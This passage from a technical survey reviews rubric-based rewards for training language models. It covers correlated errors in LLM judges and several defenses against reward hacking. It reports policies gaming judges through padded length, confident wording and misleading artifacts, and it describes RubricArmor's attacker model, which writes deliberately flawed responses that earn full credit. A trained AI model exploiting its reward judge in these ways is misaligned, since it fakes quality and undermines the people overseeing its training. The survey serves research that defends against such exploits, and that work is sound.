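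Some of these apparent errors are probably not errors. A single number for quality can't represent an essay that is strong in two related competencies and weak in the other three, so part of the leftover correlation may reflect real strengths and weaknesses in the essays. The human scores supplied with the essays had an even higher leftover correlation, 0.48.

Sunkavalli also compared the judges with trained human raters on two sets of English essays, using the same traits and statistical model for both. The judges' median was 0.19 on one set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the other, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. This reversed an earlier comparison across different essays and gives no credible evidence that language models show more halo than trained people. The result also depends heavily on the statistical model. When Sunkavalli fitted the model to the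 human scores alone, the same raters' values ranged only from 0.00 to 0.26.

Asking for each score in a separate call reduces halo. For six cheaper judges, it lowered the median leftover correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric-based grading, also grades each rule in its own call, to avoid what it calls criterion conflation. But the judge still reads the same response each time, so if it scores confident-sounding responses too high, it can do so in every call.

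### Rules that overlap in meaning

A rubric might have one rule that requires a response to mention a drug's side effects and another that requires it to warn of adverse reactions. A response that covers side effects properly earns credit twice, which gives the topic too much weight. If the judge wrongly accepts a vague remark about safety, it may do so under both rules, so one misjudgment produces two errors.

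Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, checked for such overlap using a model from educational testing. It treats each rule like an exam question. The probability that a response of quality z passes a rule is

P = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, b is the rule's difficulty and a is how sharply the rule separates good responses from bad ones. The method finds the z that best explains all the verdicts on a response and uses it as the reward, in place of the sum of points. It assumes that among responses of equal quality, passing one rule has no bearing on passing another.

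To test this assumption, the team graded 48 responses to each prompt and flagged pairs of rules whose verdicts matched more often than the fitted quality could explain. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, it flagged an average of 18.5 percent across four datasets, compared with 11.2 percent in simulated data that satisfied the assumption. Among the pairs with the least similar wording, it flagged 3.7 percent in both the real and simulated data.

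The extra dependence is mainly between rules with similar requirements. Some of it is legitimate, because the correct verdicts on similar rules are often the same. The test also can't detect an error that affects every rule, because it estimates quality from the same judge's verdicts. If the judge is too generous to long responses on every rule, the estimated quality of those responses will be too high.

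### One tactic for many rules

Writing longer responses is the most obvious tactic that could raise many rule scores at once. Some of the increase may be deserved, since the number of sentences in Zhu's constructed answers correlated at 0.63 with the number of rules they actually met. But a longer response also gives the judge more material to mistake for what a rule requires. Mahmoud and colleagues found that longer responses met more of the rules about what to include, but this doesn't show whether responses wrongly credited on one rule were also wrongly credited on others.

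The closest available evidence is a simulation by Yazdani and colleagues. They flipped some of the judge's verdicts and measured how well the resulting GRPO advantages matched those from the original verdicts, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The table shows how much higher their quality estimate scored than a simple count of the rules passed. The expected number of flipped verdicts is the same in every row.

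| Errors introduced | Lead over a simple count (points) |
| --- | --- |
| False credit and false denial, on 30 percent of the rules | +5.1 |
| False credit, on all rules | +0.7 |
| False credit and false denial, on all rules | −0.8 |
| False credit, tied to response length | −1.2 |

When the errors affected only some of the rules, the quality estimate did clearly better than the count, probably because verdicts on the other rules showed which rules had become unreliable. When longer responses received more false credit, they passed many rules together, as good responses do, and the estimate did worse than the count in all 19 settings tested.

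The comparison slightly favors the simple count because the original advantages also came from a count. It used artificial errors, so it shows what would happen if false credit depended on length, but not how often that happens.

### How well errors average out

The formula for the effective number of ensemble members also applies to rules if the rules have equal weights, their errors have equal variance, and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ.

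If errors on separate rules had a correlation of 0.3, ten rules would average out errors only as well as 2.7 independent rules, and thirty rules only as well as 3.1. The 0.3 is a hypothetical value. The table compares these results with those for Zhu's measurement.

| Correlation between errors | 10 rules | 30 rules | Unlimited rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | no limit |
| 0.063 (measured by Zhu) | 6.4 | 10.6 | 15.9 |
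| 0.3 (illustrative) | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

The effective number describes only how well grading errors average out. Adding rules can still fix omissions when it no longer reduces grading errors much.

### Giving correlated rules less weight

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, use the same reasoning to limit how often a rubric prefers the worse of two responses. They treat each rule as a vote for one of the two. On average, the vote favors the better response by an amount μ, with noise of variance σ² around that average. For m equally weighted rules, the total lead is mμ, and the variance of the total noise is

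mσ² · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The rubric chooses wrongly only if the noise cancels the lead. If the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the probability of this is at most

exp(−(effective number of rules) · μ² / (2σ²))

If μ and σ are equal and the noise is independent between rules, ten rules combined have an error probability of at most 0.7 percent. With a correlation of 0.3, that bound rises to 26 percent, and using thirty rules lowers it only to 21 percent. Noise here means anything that makes a rule's vote differ from the true preference, including grading errors.

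The method then gives less weight to rules whose scores resemble those of other rules. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the rule scores and **1** is a list of ones, the weights are proportional to

Σ^(−1/2) · **1**

For instance, if three rules have equal variance, and two have a correlation of 0.8 while the third is independent of both, the two correlated rules each get about 30 percent of the weight and the independent one gets about 40. The correlated rules' combined weight falls from 67 percent under equal weights to about 60 percent, so the correction is mild.

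The team tested three ways to weight the same generated rules, with GPT-4o as the judge. They used 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench and about 10,200 from PPE, a collection of human preferences.

| Weights | JudgeBench accuracy (%) | PPE accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Chosen by a language model | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| Adjusted for correlation | 73.3 | 73.7 |

The JudgeBench differences are small for a test of 350 pairs, but the larger test gives the same order. When the team let the method generate more rules, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0 to 66.3 percent with equal weights but only from 73.3 to 73.1 percent with adjusted weights. This would be expected if many of the later rules repeated earlier ones.

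A 4-billion-parameter policy also scored higher on BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, when trained with the adjusted weights (82.8 percent) than with equal weights (81.3 percent). It scored 77.9 percent before training.

However, the covariance matrix comes from unlabeled scores, so the method can't distinguish two rules that good responses really satisfy together from two rules that the judge misgrades together. It reduces the weights in both cases. It also offers little protection against a tactic that affects every rule. If all pairs of rules have the same correlation and all scores have the same variance, the formula returns equal weights, however high the correlation is.

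### When correcting one error exposes another

Correlation between the parts of a reward can also change how far a policy can safely optimize them. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) studies rewards that combine several models, each for a different aspect of quality. Each component has a proxy point, the score beyond which further increases go along with lower quality. The paper found that correlation between the components significantly affects where these points lie. A limit found by optimizing one component alone may therefore be wrong when the policy optimizes all of them.

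Their remedy turns the proxy points into constraints. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version for a single reward model that keeps the policy close to its starting point while holding its reward to the target. The correlations in the original study are between component scores, so the result doesn't show that shared grading errors moved the proxy points.

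Biases can be connected in a similar way. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against a learned reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy remained at their starting levels, so the effect came from the penalty, not from reinforcement learning in general. The team ran each setting with four random seeds.

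One explanation is that features such as length and confidence partly predict quality and are correlated with each other. A penalty on length leaves the reward for confidence in place, so training pushes the policy toward confidence instead.

Ordinary tests can miss this because they apply the corrected reward to a fixed set of responses. The correction may look successful on that set but work differently on the responses the policy learns to write. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the policy to another bias or lowers true quality, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. Developers need to examine responses from the newly trained policy and track several features in them. The team reviewed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported enough evidence to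 show that a correction had removed a bias rather than shifted the policy to another one.

The theory also covers rubric-based rewards, but the training experiment didn't use one. A new rule against long answers would be a correction of this kind. If the judge also gives false credit for confident wording on many rules, the policy could shift to confident wording as its responses get shorter.

### Comparing rules with ensemble members

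The evidence so far is consistent with rules sharing less error than ensemble members do. Zhu's correlation of 0.063 between errors on different rules is far below both the 0.5 to 0.6 that Afrin and Shihab estimated for four reward models and the 0.39 that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports for nine language model judges. Those nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

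*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found a similar overlap when different judges graded the same rules. The study compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing an explanation. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96.0 percent of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if their errors were independent. Some of these apparent errors may not be real, because the human raters may have followed conventions missing from the rubric.

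These comparisons use different responses, tasks and models, so they don't show that rules are safer than ensemble members. Zhu's checklist was also unusually easy to grade. Training a policy would probably raise the correlation between errors on different rules, because a tactic that gets false credit on ten rules increases the reward more than one that gets it on a single rule.

A fair comparison would need responses with a verified verdict for every rule and several judges that grade each rule. The same data would then provide two measurements:

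- **Rule-level error correlation:** how often one judge makes errors on different rules in the same response.
- **Member-level error correlation:** how often different judges make errors on the same rule in the same response.

Researchers would calculate both correlations among responses to the same prompt, then repeat the calculation as the policy trains against the rubric to see which rises faster. Rao and Callison-Burch's data nearly suit this test because they include human labels on individual rules and verdicts from several judges. But the data come from existing benchmarks, so they could show only how the two correlations compare before a policy starts to exploit the judges.

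## Does combining ensembles with rules, or revising the rules, close the gaps?

Grading errors and omissions need different remedies. A second judge can catch some grading errors, and new or rewritten rules can cover some omissions. Both approaches have produced better policies, but in the one experiment where training ran long enough for quality to fall, the remedy reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

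### Two judges for one rubric

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with two judges that graded every response against the same rubric. They call the method Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles (RaRE). Each judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating, so RaRE combines overall scores rather than verdicts on separate rules.

RaRE changes a plain average by giving more weight to the more confident judge and ignoring responses on which the judges strongly disagree.

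RaRE measures a judge's confidence from the probability it assigns to each rating from 1 to 5. It calculates the average rating and the variance, then weights the judge by 1/(1 + variance). Suppose one judge assigns all its probability to 4, while another splits it evenly between 2 and 4. The first judge has a variance of 0, so its weight is 1. The second has an average of 3 and a variance of 1, so its weight is 0.5. The combined rating is (4 + 0.5 · 3)/1.5, or about 3.7, compared with 3.5 for a plain average.

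If the ratings differ by more than a set percentage of the rating scale, RaRE replaces the response's reward with the mean reward of the other responses in its group. On medical questions, the threshold was 30 percent, or 1.2 points. GRPO then gives the response an advantage of zero, so the update neither reinforces nor suppresses it. An uncertainty penalty would instead lower the reward and push the policy away from the response.

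The table shows results on the English part of HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the main evaluator, so the team also had a model from another family, GLM-5.3-Flash, grade some of the policies' responses.

| Training judges | Combination | Graded by GPT-4o-mini (%) | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained policy) | – | 25.7 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | – | 29.6 | 28.5 |
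| DeepSeek-V3.1 | – | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 30.7 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average without disagreements | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence-weighted | 33.0 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Average without disagreements | 29.5 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence-weighted without disagreements | 36.4 | 35.5 |

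The plain average did worse than the better of its two judges. The full method did best with both evaluators, so the overlap between judge and evaluator doesn't explain its lead. But with GLM-5.3-Flash as the evaluator, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair fell behind DeepSeek alone.

The gains may also depend on chance. In a test on 1,000 prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 31.4 percent when RaRE kept every response, 27.3 when it dropped 2 percent of them and 33.0 when it dropped 5 percent. There is no obvious reason why dropping a few responses would hurt so much if dropping more helps, so much of this pattern may come from differences between training runs. The team reports repeated training runs only for science questions, where RaRE scored 41.2 percent and the best single judge 40.6. That difference is not statistically significant.

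In four additional runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, the filter dropped about 25 percent of responses. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6 percent of these cases, so the disagreements came almost entirely from its leniency. In one case, the rubric required the response to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The response argued that overriding the refusal could be justified, yet GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

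Dropping that response keeps the policy from learning from the false credit, but it doesn't teach the policy that the response was bad. Worst-case scoring would, because it uses the lower rating, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it.

The filter can't catch errors that both judges make, which may include a preference for length. The untrained policy reached the limit of about 4,000 characters in 4 percent of its responses, compared with 43 percent after training with GPT-4o-mini and 76 percent after training with DeepSeek. On 132 HealthBench prompts about emergencies, all the trained policies, including those trained with either ensemble, scored lower than the untrained one. Each run lasted only 100 steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether using two judges delays overoptimization.

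### Do judges from different families err independently?

RaRE paired judges from different companies so that their strengths might complement each other. Studies of many language models suggest that using models from different companies provides only limited independence.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On a second set of 349 models, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random picking.

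More accurate models make fewer errors, but when two of them are both wrong, they are more likely to agree. According to the regression for the 71 models, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree about 60 percent of the time when both are wrong. This rises to about 74 percent if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 points.

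Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two independent models that each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65.3 percent of them. If they actually agree on 75 percent, CAPA is about 0.28. The full version of CAPA also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option. Among 130 models, pairs from different developers with similar accuracy had higher CAPA when the models were more accurate.

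Goel and colleagues also found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, compared with 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41 percent right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51 percent. For all nine judges, similarity was still associated with higher scores after the team controlled for accuracy. A judge that resembles the policy may therefore be especially likely to give credit for the policy's mistakes, though the evidence is correlational.

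These studies mostly measure whether models choose the same answer. For yes-or-no verdicts on rules, it matters more whether judges are wrong about the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured this for nine judges from seven model families. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different ones. Each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of judges from different families. One of these pairs was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60.

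Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of judges from 2.2 to 1.9, as did asking all nine to reason step by step. Except for one method that gave unstable results, more elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent judges. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

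The panel never beat its best member by more than 0.2 points in that study, but this isn't always so. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, making the 21 configurations equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. The panel still outperformed every individual judge, so a panel can be useful even if most of its members are redundant.

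At a correlation of 0.39, a second judge adds the equivalent of about 0.4 independent judges, and the next seven together add only 0.7. This favors small ensembles such as RaRE. But the correlations come from classification tasks, and training a policy against the judges could raise them.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout, the method of Yang and colleagues, keeps a single judge and varies which rules count toward the reward. At each training step, it randomly selects a fraction f of each prompt's rules to drop and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining rules, so their scores stay comparable.

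On average, this doesn't change which response the rubric favors, but it makes an advantage that depends on a single rule less reliable. Suppose a response leads its group's average by d_k points on rule k. If each rule drops out independently, then:

expected lead = (1 − f) · Σ d_k

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) · Σ d_k²

One response might lead by 4 points on a single rule, and another by 1 point on each of four rules. With f = 0.5, both have an expected lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The first loses its entire lead half the time, while the second does so only one time in 16. A trick that satisfies one valuable rule should therefore be harder to learn than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

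They trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and scored them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter policy. False credit is the share of rules that the training judge credited and the gold judge rejected.

| Questions | Rules dropped | Peak gold score (%) | Gold score, steps 400–600 (%) | False credit, steps 400–600 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
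| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout barely changed the peak on medical questions and raised it slightly on science questions. It mainly slowed the decline after the peak. By step 600, the gold score on science questions had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 points with 30 percent dropout and 16.4 points with 50 percent. The best setting prevented only about a quarter of the fall. This makes sense because the judge still gives the same false credit whenever a rule is active.

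On medical questions, dropping 60 percent of the rules led to a slightly lower gold score than training without dropout, perhaps because the remaining rules covered too little. Giving more weight to the rules that best separated the responses in a group led to a gold score of 27.0 percent, the lowest of all the medical runs with this policy.

Most settings had only one training run, and two runs of the same setting can differ by about 3 points. With a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, two runs with 50 percent dropout averaged 26.2 and 23.1 percent over steps 400 to 600, while training without dropout averaged 23.2 percent. The 2-point gain for the larger policy in medicine could therefore be chance, though the 7-point gain in science is less likely to be.

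### Dropping near-duplicate rules together

Rubrics often state the same requirement more than once. In one training rubric, about an elbow injury in young children, three rules all require the answer to mention that the injury becomes rare after about age 5. If random dropout removes one of these rules, the other two still reward the same sentence.

If r rules always receive the same verdict and each drops out independently with probability f, the chance that all of them drop out is f^r. With f = 0.5 and three rules, this is 12.5 percent. If they always drop out together, the chance is f, or 50 percent.

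Block Dropout groups rules with similar wording before training and drops whole groups. Yang and colleagues compared it with ordinary dropout for three policy sizes in medicine and science, dropping about half of the rules each time. In all six comparisons, Block Dropout raised the gold score, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, and reduced false credit, by 1.3 to 3.4 points.

The largest gain, 2.8 points, again comes from the 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions. The team ran each method twice there and compared the later runs, in which Block Dropout scored 25.9 percent and ordinary dropout scored 23.1. In the earlier runs, Block Dropout scored lower, 25.1 percent to 26.2. Averaged over both runs, its lead is less than 1 point.

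Grouping rules by similar wording also misses some groups of rules that a policy can satisfy with the same trick. For example, confident language might earn false credit on a rule about dosage and another about follow-up care, which Block Dropout would probably put in different groups. Grouping rules by the judge's verdicts could identify such rules. In an offline test with groups made this way, the average correlation between a dropped rule and the most similar remaining one fell from 0.41 to 0.07, but the team didn't train a policy with these groups.

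### Writing new rules during training

Dropout can't supply rules that are missing from a rubric. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) instead add rules as the policy changes. In their example, a rubric for a question about detecting carbon dioxide gives credit for mentioning that limewater turns milky. A response that also adds irrelevant chemistry gets the same full credit as one that also usefully explains that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

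At each training step, the method takes eight responses to a prompt from the current policy and eight from an earlier version. A language model, o3-mini, compares them in pairs and writes rules for important differences that the rubric doesn't cover. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight new rules to the rubric and then updates the policy.

The team offers a theoretical reason to expect this to help. Suppose true quality is a weighted sum of rules, the rubric omits some of them, and the judge grades every rule correctly. The missing rules can then distort the policy's average update by at most an amount proportional to their total weight, so adding a missing rule lowers this limit. But the proof doesn't cover a new rule that rewards something worthless, and no person checks the rules that o3-mini writes.

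The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter policy on general requests.

| Rules used in training | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written rules | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human-written and fixed general rules | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human-written rules and new ones from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
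| Human-written rules and new ones from pairs | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Comparing pairs of responses worked better than examining one response at a time. The new rules raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 points over human-written rules alone, but by only 2.4 points after adjustment for length. Much of the improvement came with longer responses, which is reason for caution, since policies often exploit rubrics by writing longer responses. On GPQA-Diamond, where length can't earn credit, accuracy rose from 36.2 to 38.1 percent. The experiments don't show whether the new rules delay an eventual decline.

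### Adding rules against known tricks

A simpler remedy is to add the same rules against known tricks to every rubric. *AdvancedIF* (2025) did this for a policy trained to follow complex instructions. When the team removed these rules, the policy tended to write overlong responses or include odd artifacts that misled the judge into giving high rewards. Its responses were more coherent and relevant with the rules in place. The observation is qualitative, so it doesn't show how much the rules helped.

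The fixed general rules that Rezaei and colleagues tested lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 2 points but raised the length-adjusted rate by 2.3, as one would expect if the rules discouraged padding. Gunjal and colleagues' rules against typical mistakes made no difference. Those rules came from a language model's predictions, whereas the rules in *AdvancedIF* targeted known failures, so negative rules may work best when they describe things that policies actually do.

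Developers can write such rules only after they discover the trick. A new rule may also push the policy toward another trick, as the length penalty did in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor searches for tricks before the policy has a chance to learn them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe a loop that repeats the following steps for each prompt:

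1. A language model, the attacker, writes a response that is supposed to meet every rule but fail the task. It also describes the flaw.
2. A judge checks that the response gets full credit. A second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the flaw is real and serious.
3. Another model revises the rubric. RubricArmor accepts the revision only if the flawed response now fails at least one rule and a reviewer confirms that the valid rules are intact.

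The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric covers only the capital's name, and the revised rubric also covers the location.

Across nine sets of response pairs, the revised rubrics gave the better response a higher score in 77.1 percent of cases on average, compared with 70.1 percent for the original rubrics and 74.0 percent for the method from *Chasing the Tail*. Accuracy fell to 71.7 percent when the attacker only described possible flaws, and to 72.8 percent when it wrote ordinary responses without deliberate flaws. Having the attacker write a deliberately bad response therefore improved the rubrics more than asking a model to criticize its own rubric.

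The revised rubrics were hardly longer than the originals (on one benchmark, the average number of rules rose from 4.4 to 4.7), so most of the improvement came from better rules rather than additional ones. More precise rules can reduce grading errors as well as omissions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the revisions raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 63.4 to 71.5 percent.

The team then trained three policies with 3 to 7 billion parameters. RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure, though often by a small margin. The 7-billion-parameter policy had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 28.9 percent before training. Training raised it to 30.2 percent with the original rubrics, 32.4 percent with the best competing method and 33.6 percent with RubricArmor. The same policy's average score on HealthBench-Hard rose from 28.9 to 32.2 percent, although its training prompts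 came from general conversations.

Like the members of an ensemble, RubricArmor's components can share errors, because the same language model serves as the attacker, the judge that confirms flaws, and the repairer and reviewer of the rubric. If that model doesn't recognize a certain kind of false claim, it won't use such claims in an attack or confirm them as flaws. A different model could fill one of these roles, but its errors might still overlap with the first model's.

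The training runs were also short, with each policy receiving about 47 updates over three passes through 2,000 prompts in batches of 128. In the Rubric Dropout experiments, the gold score started to fall only after about 200 steps. The setups differ, but 47 updates are probably too few to show whether a policy would eventually find tricks that the attacker missed.

### What the defenses cost

The table compares the main resources each defense requires. It assumes that the reward model defenses use five ensemble members and that a judge grades the whole rubric in one call.

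| Defense | Reward models trained | Scoring each response | Other work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model ensemble | 5 | 5 reward model runs | Preference labels |
| Weight averaging | 5 | 1 reward model run | Preference labels |
| Rubric with one judge | 0 | 1 judge call | A rubric for each prompt |
| RaRE | 0 | 2 judge calls | A rubric for each prompt |
| Rubric Dropout | 0 | 1 judge call | A rubric for each prompt; Block Dropout also groups the rules once |
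| Rules added during training | 0 | 1 judge call | A starting rubric; 8 extra responses and 8 comparisons each time a prompt is used |
| RubricArmor | 0 | 1 judge call | Up to 7 rounds of attack and repair for each prompt |

The rubric methods avoid training a reward model, but one call to a large judge can take more computation than five reward model runs. Rubric Dropout adds the least computation to a rubric because it needs no extra judge calls. RubricArmor's extra work comes before training, and developers can reuse the finished rubrics.

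Adding a second judge can cost less than switching to a better one. For a run with 6,400 responses, RaRE's judge fees were $4.46, with $3.47 for DeepSeek and $0.99 for GPT-4o-mini. Using GPT-4o as the only judge cost $18.42 and produced a worse policy, which scored 33.5 percent on HealthBench. Liu and colleagues called the two judges one after the other, which doubled the scoring time from about 1 second per batch to about 2. Calling them at the same time would avoid most of this delay.

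Human effort depends mainly on who writes the rubrics. For Rezaei and colleagues' training data, people wrote about 49,000 rules for 3,364 prompts, roughly 15 per prompt. Experts wrote the rules for science and math questions. Policies trained on human-written rules did better than those trained on model-written ones on seven of nine measures. But the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates were almost the same, at 28.0 and 28.2 percent, so the extra work had no clear benefit there.

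All these defenses also need an independent check during training, which adds to their cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge in the Rubric Dropout experiments, costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Yang and colleagues therefore used it only every 20 steps, on a separate set of prompts, which was still frequent enough to see when the gold score peaked.
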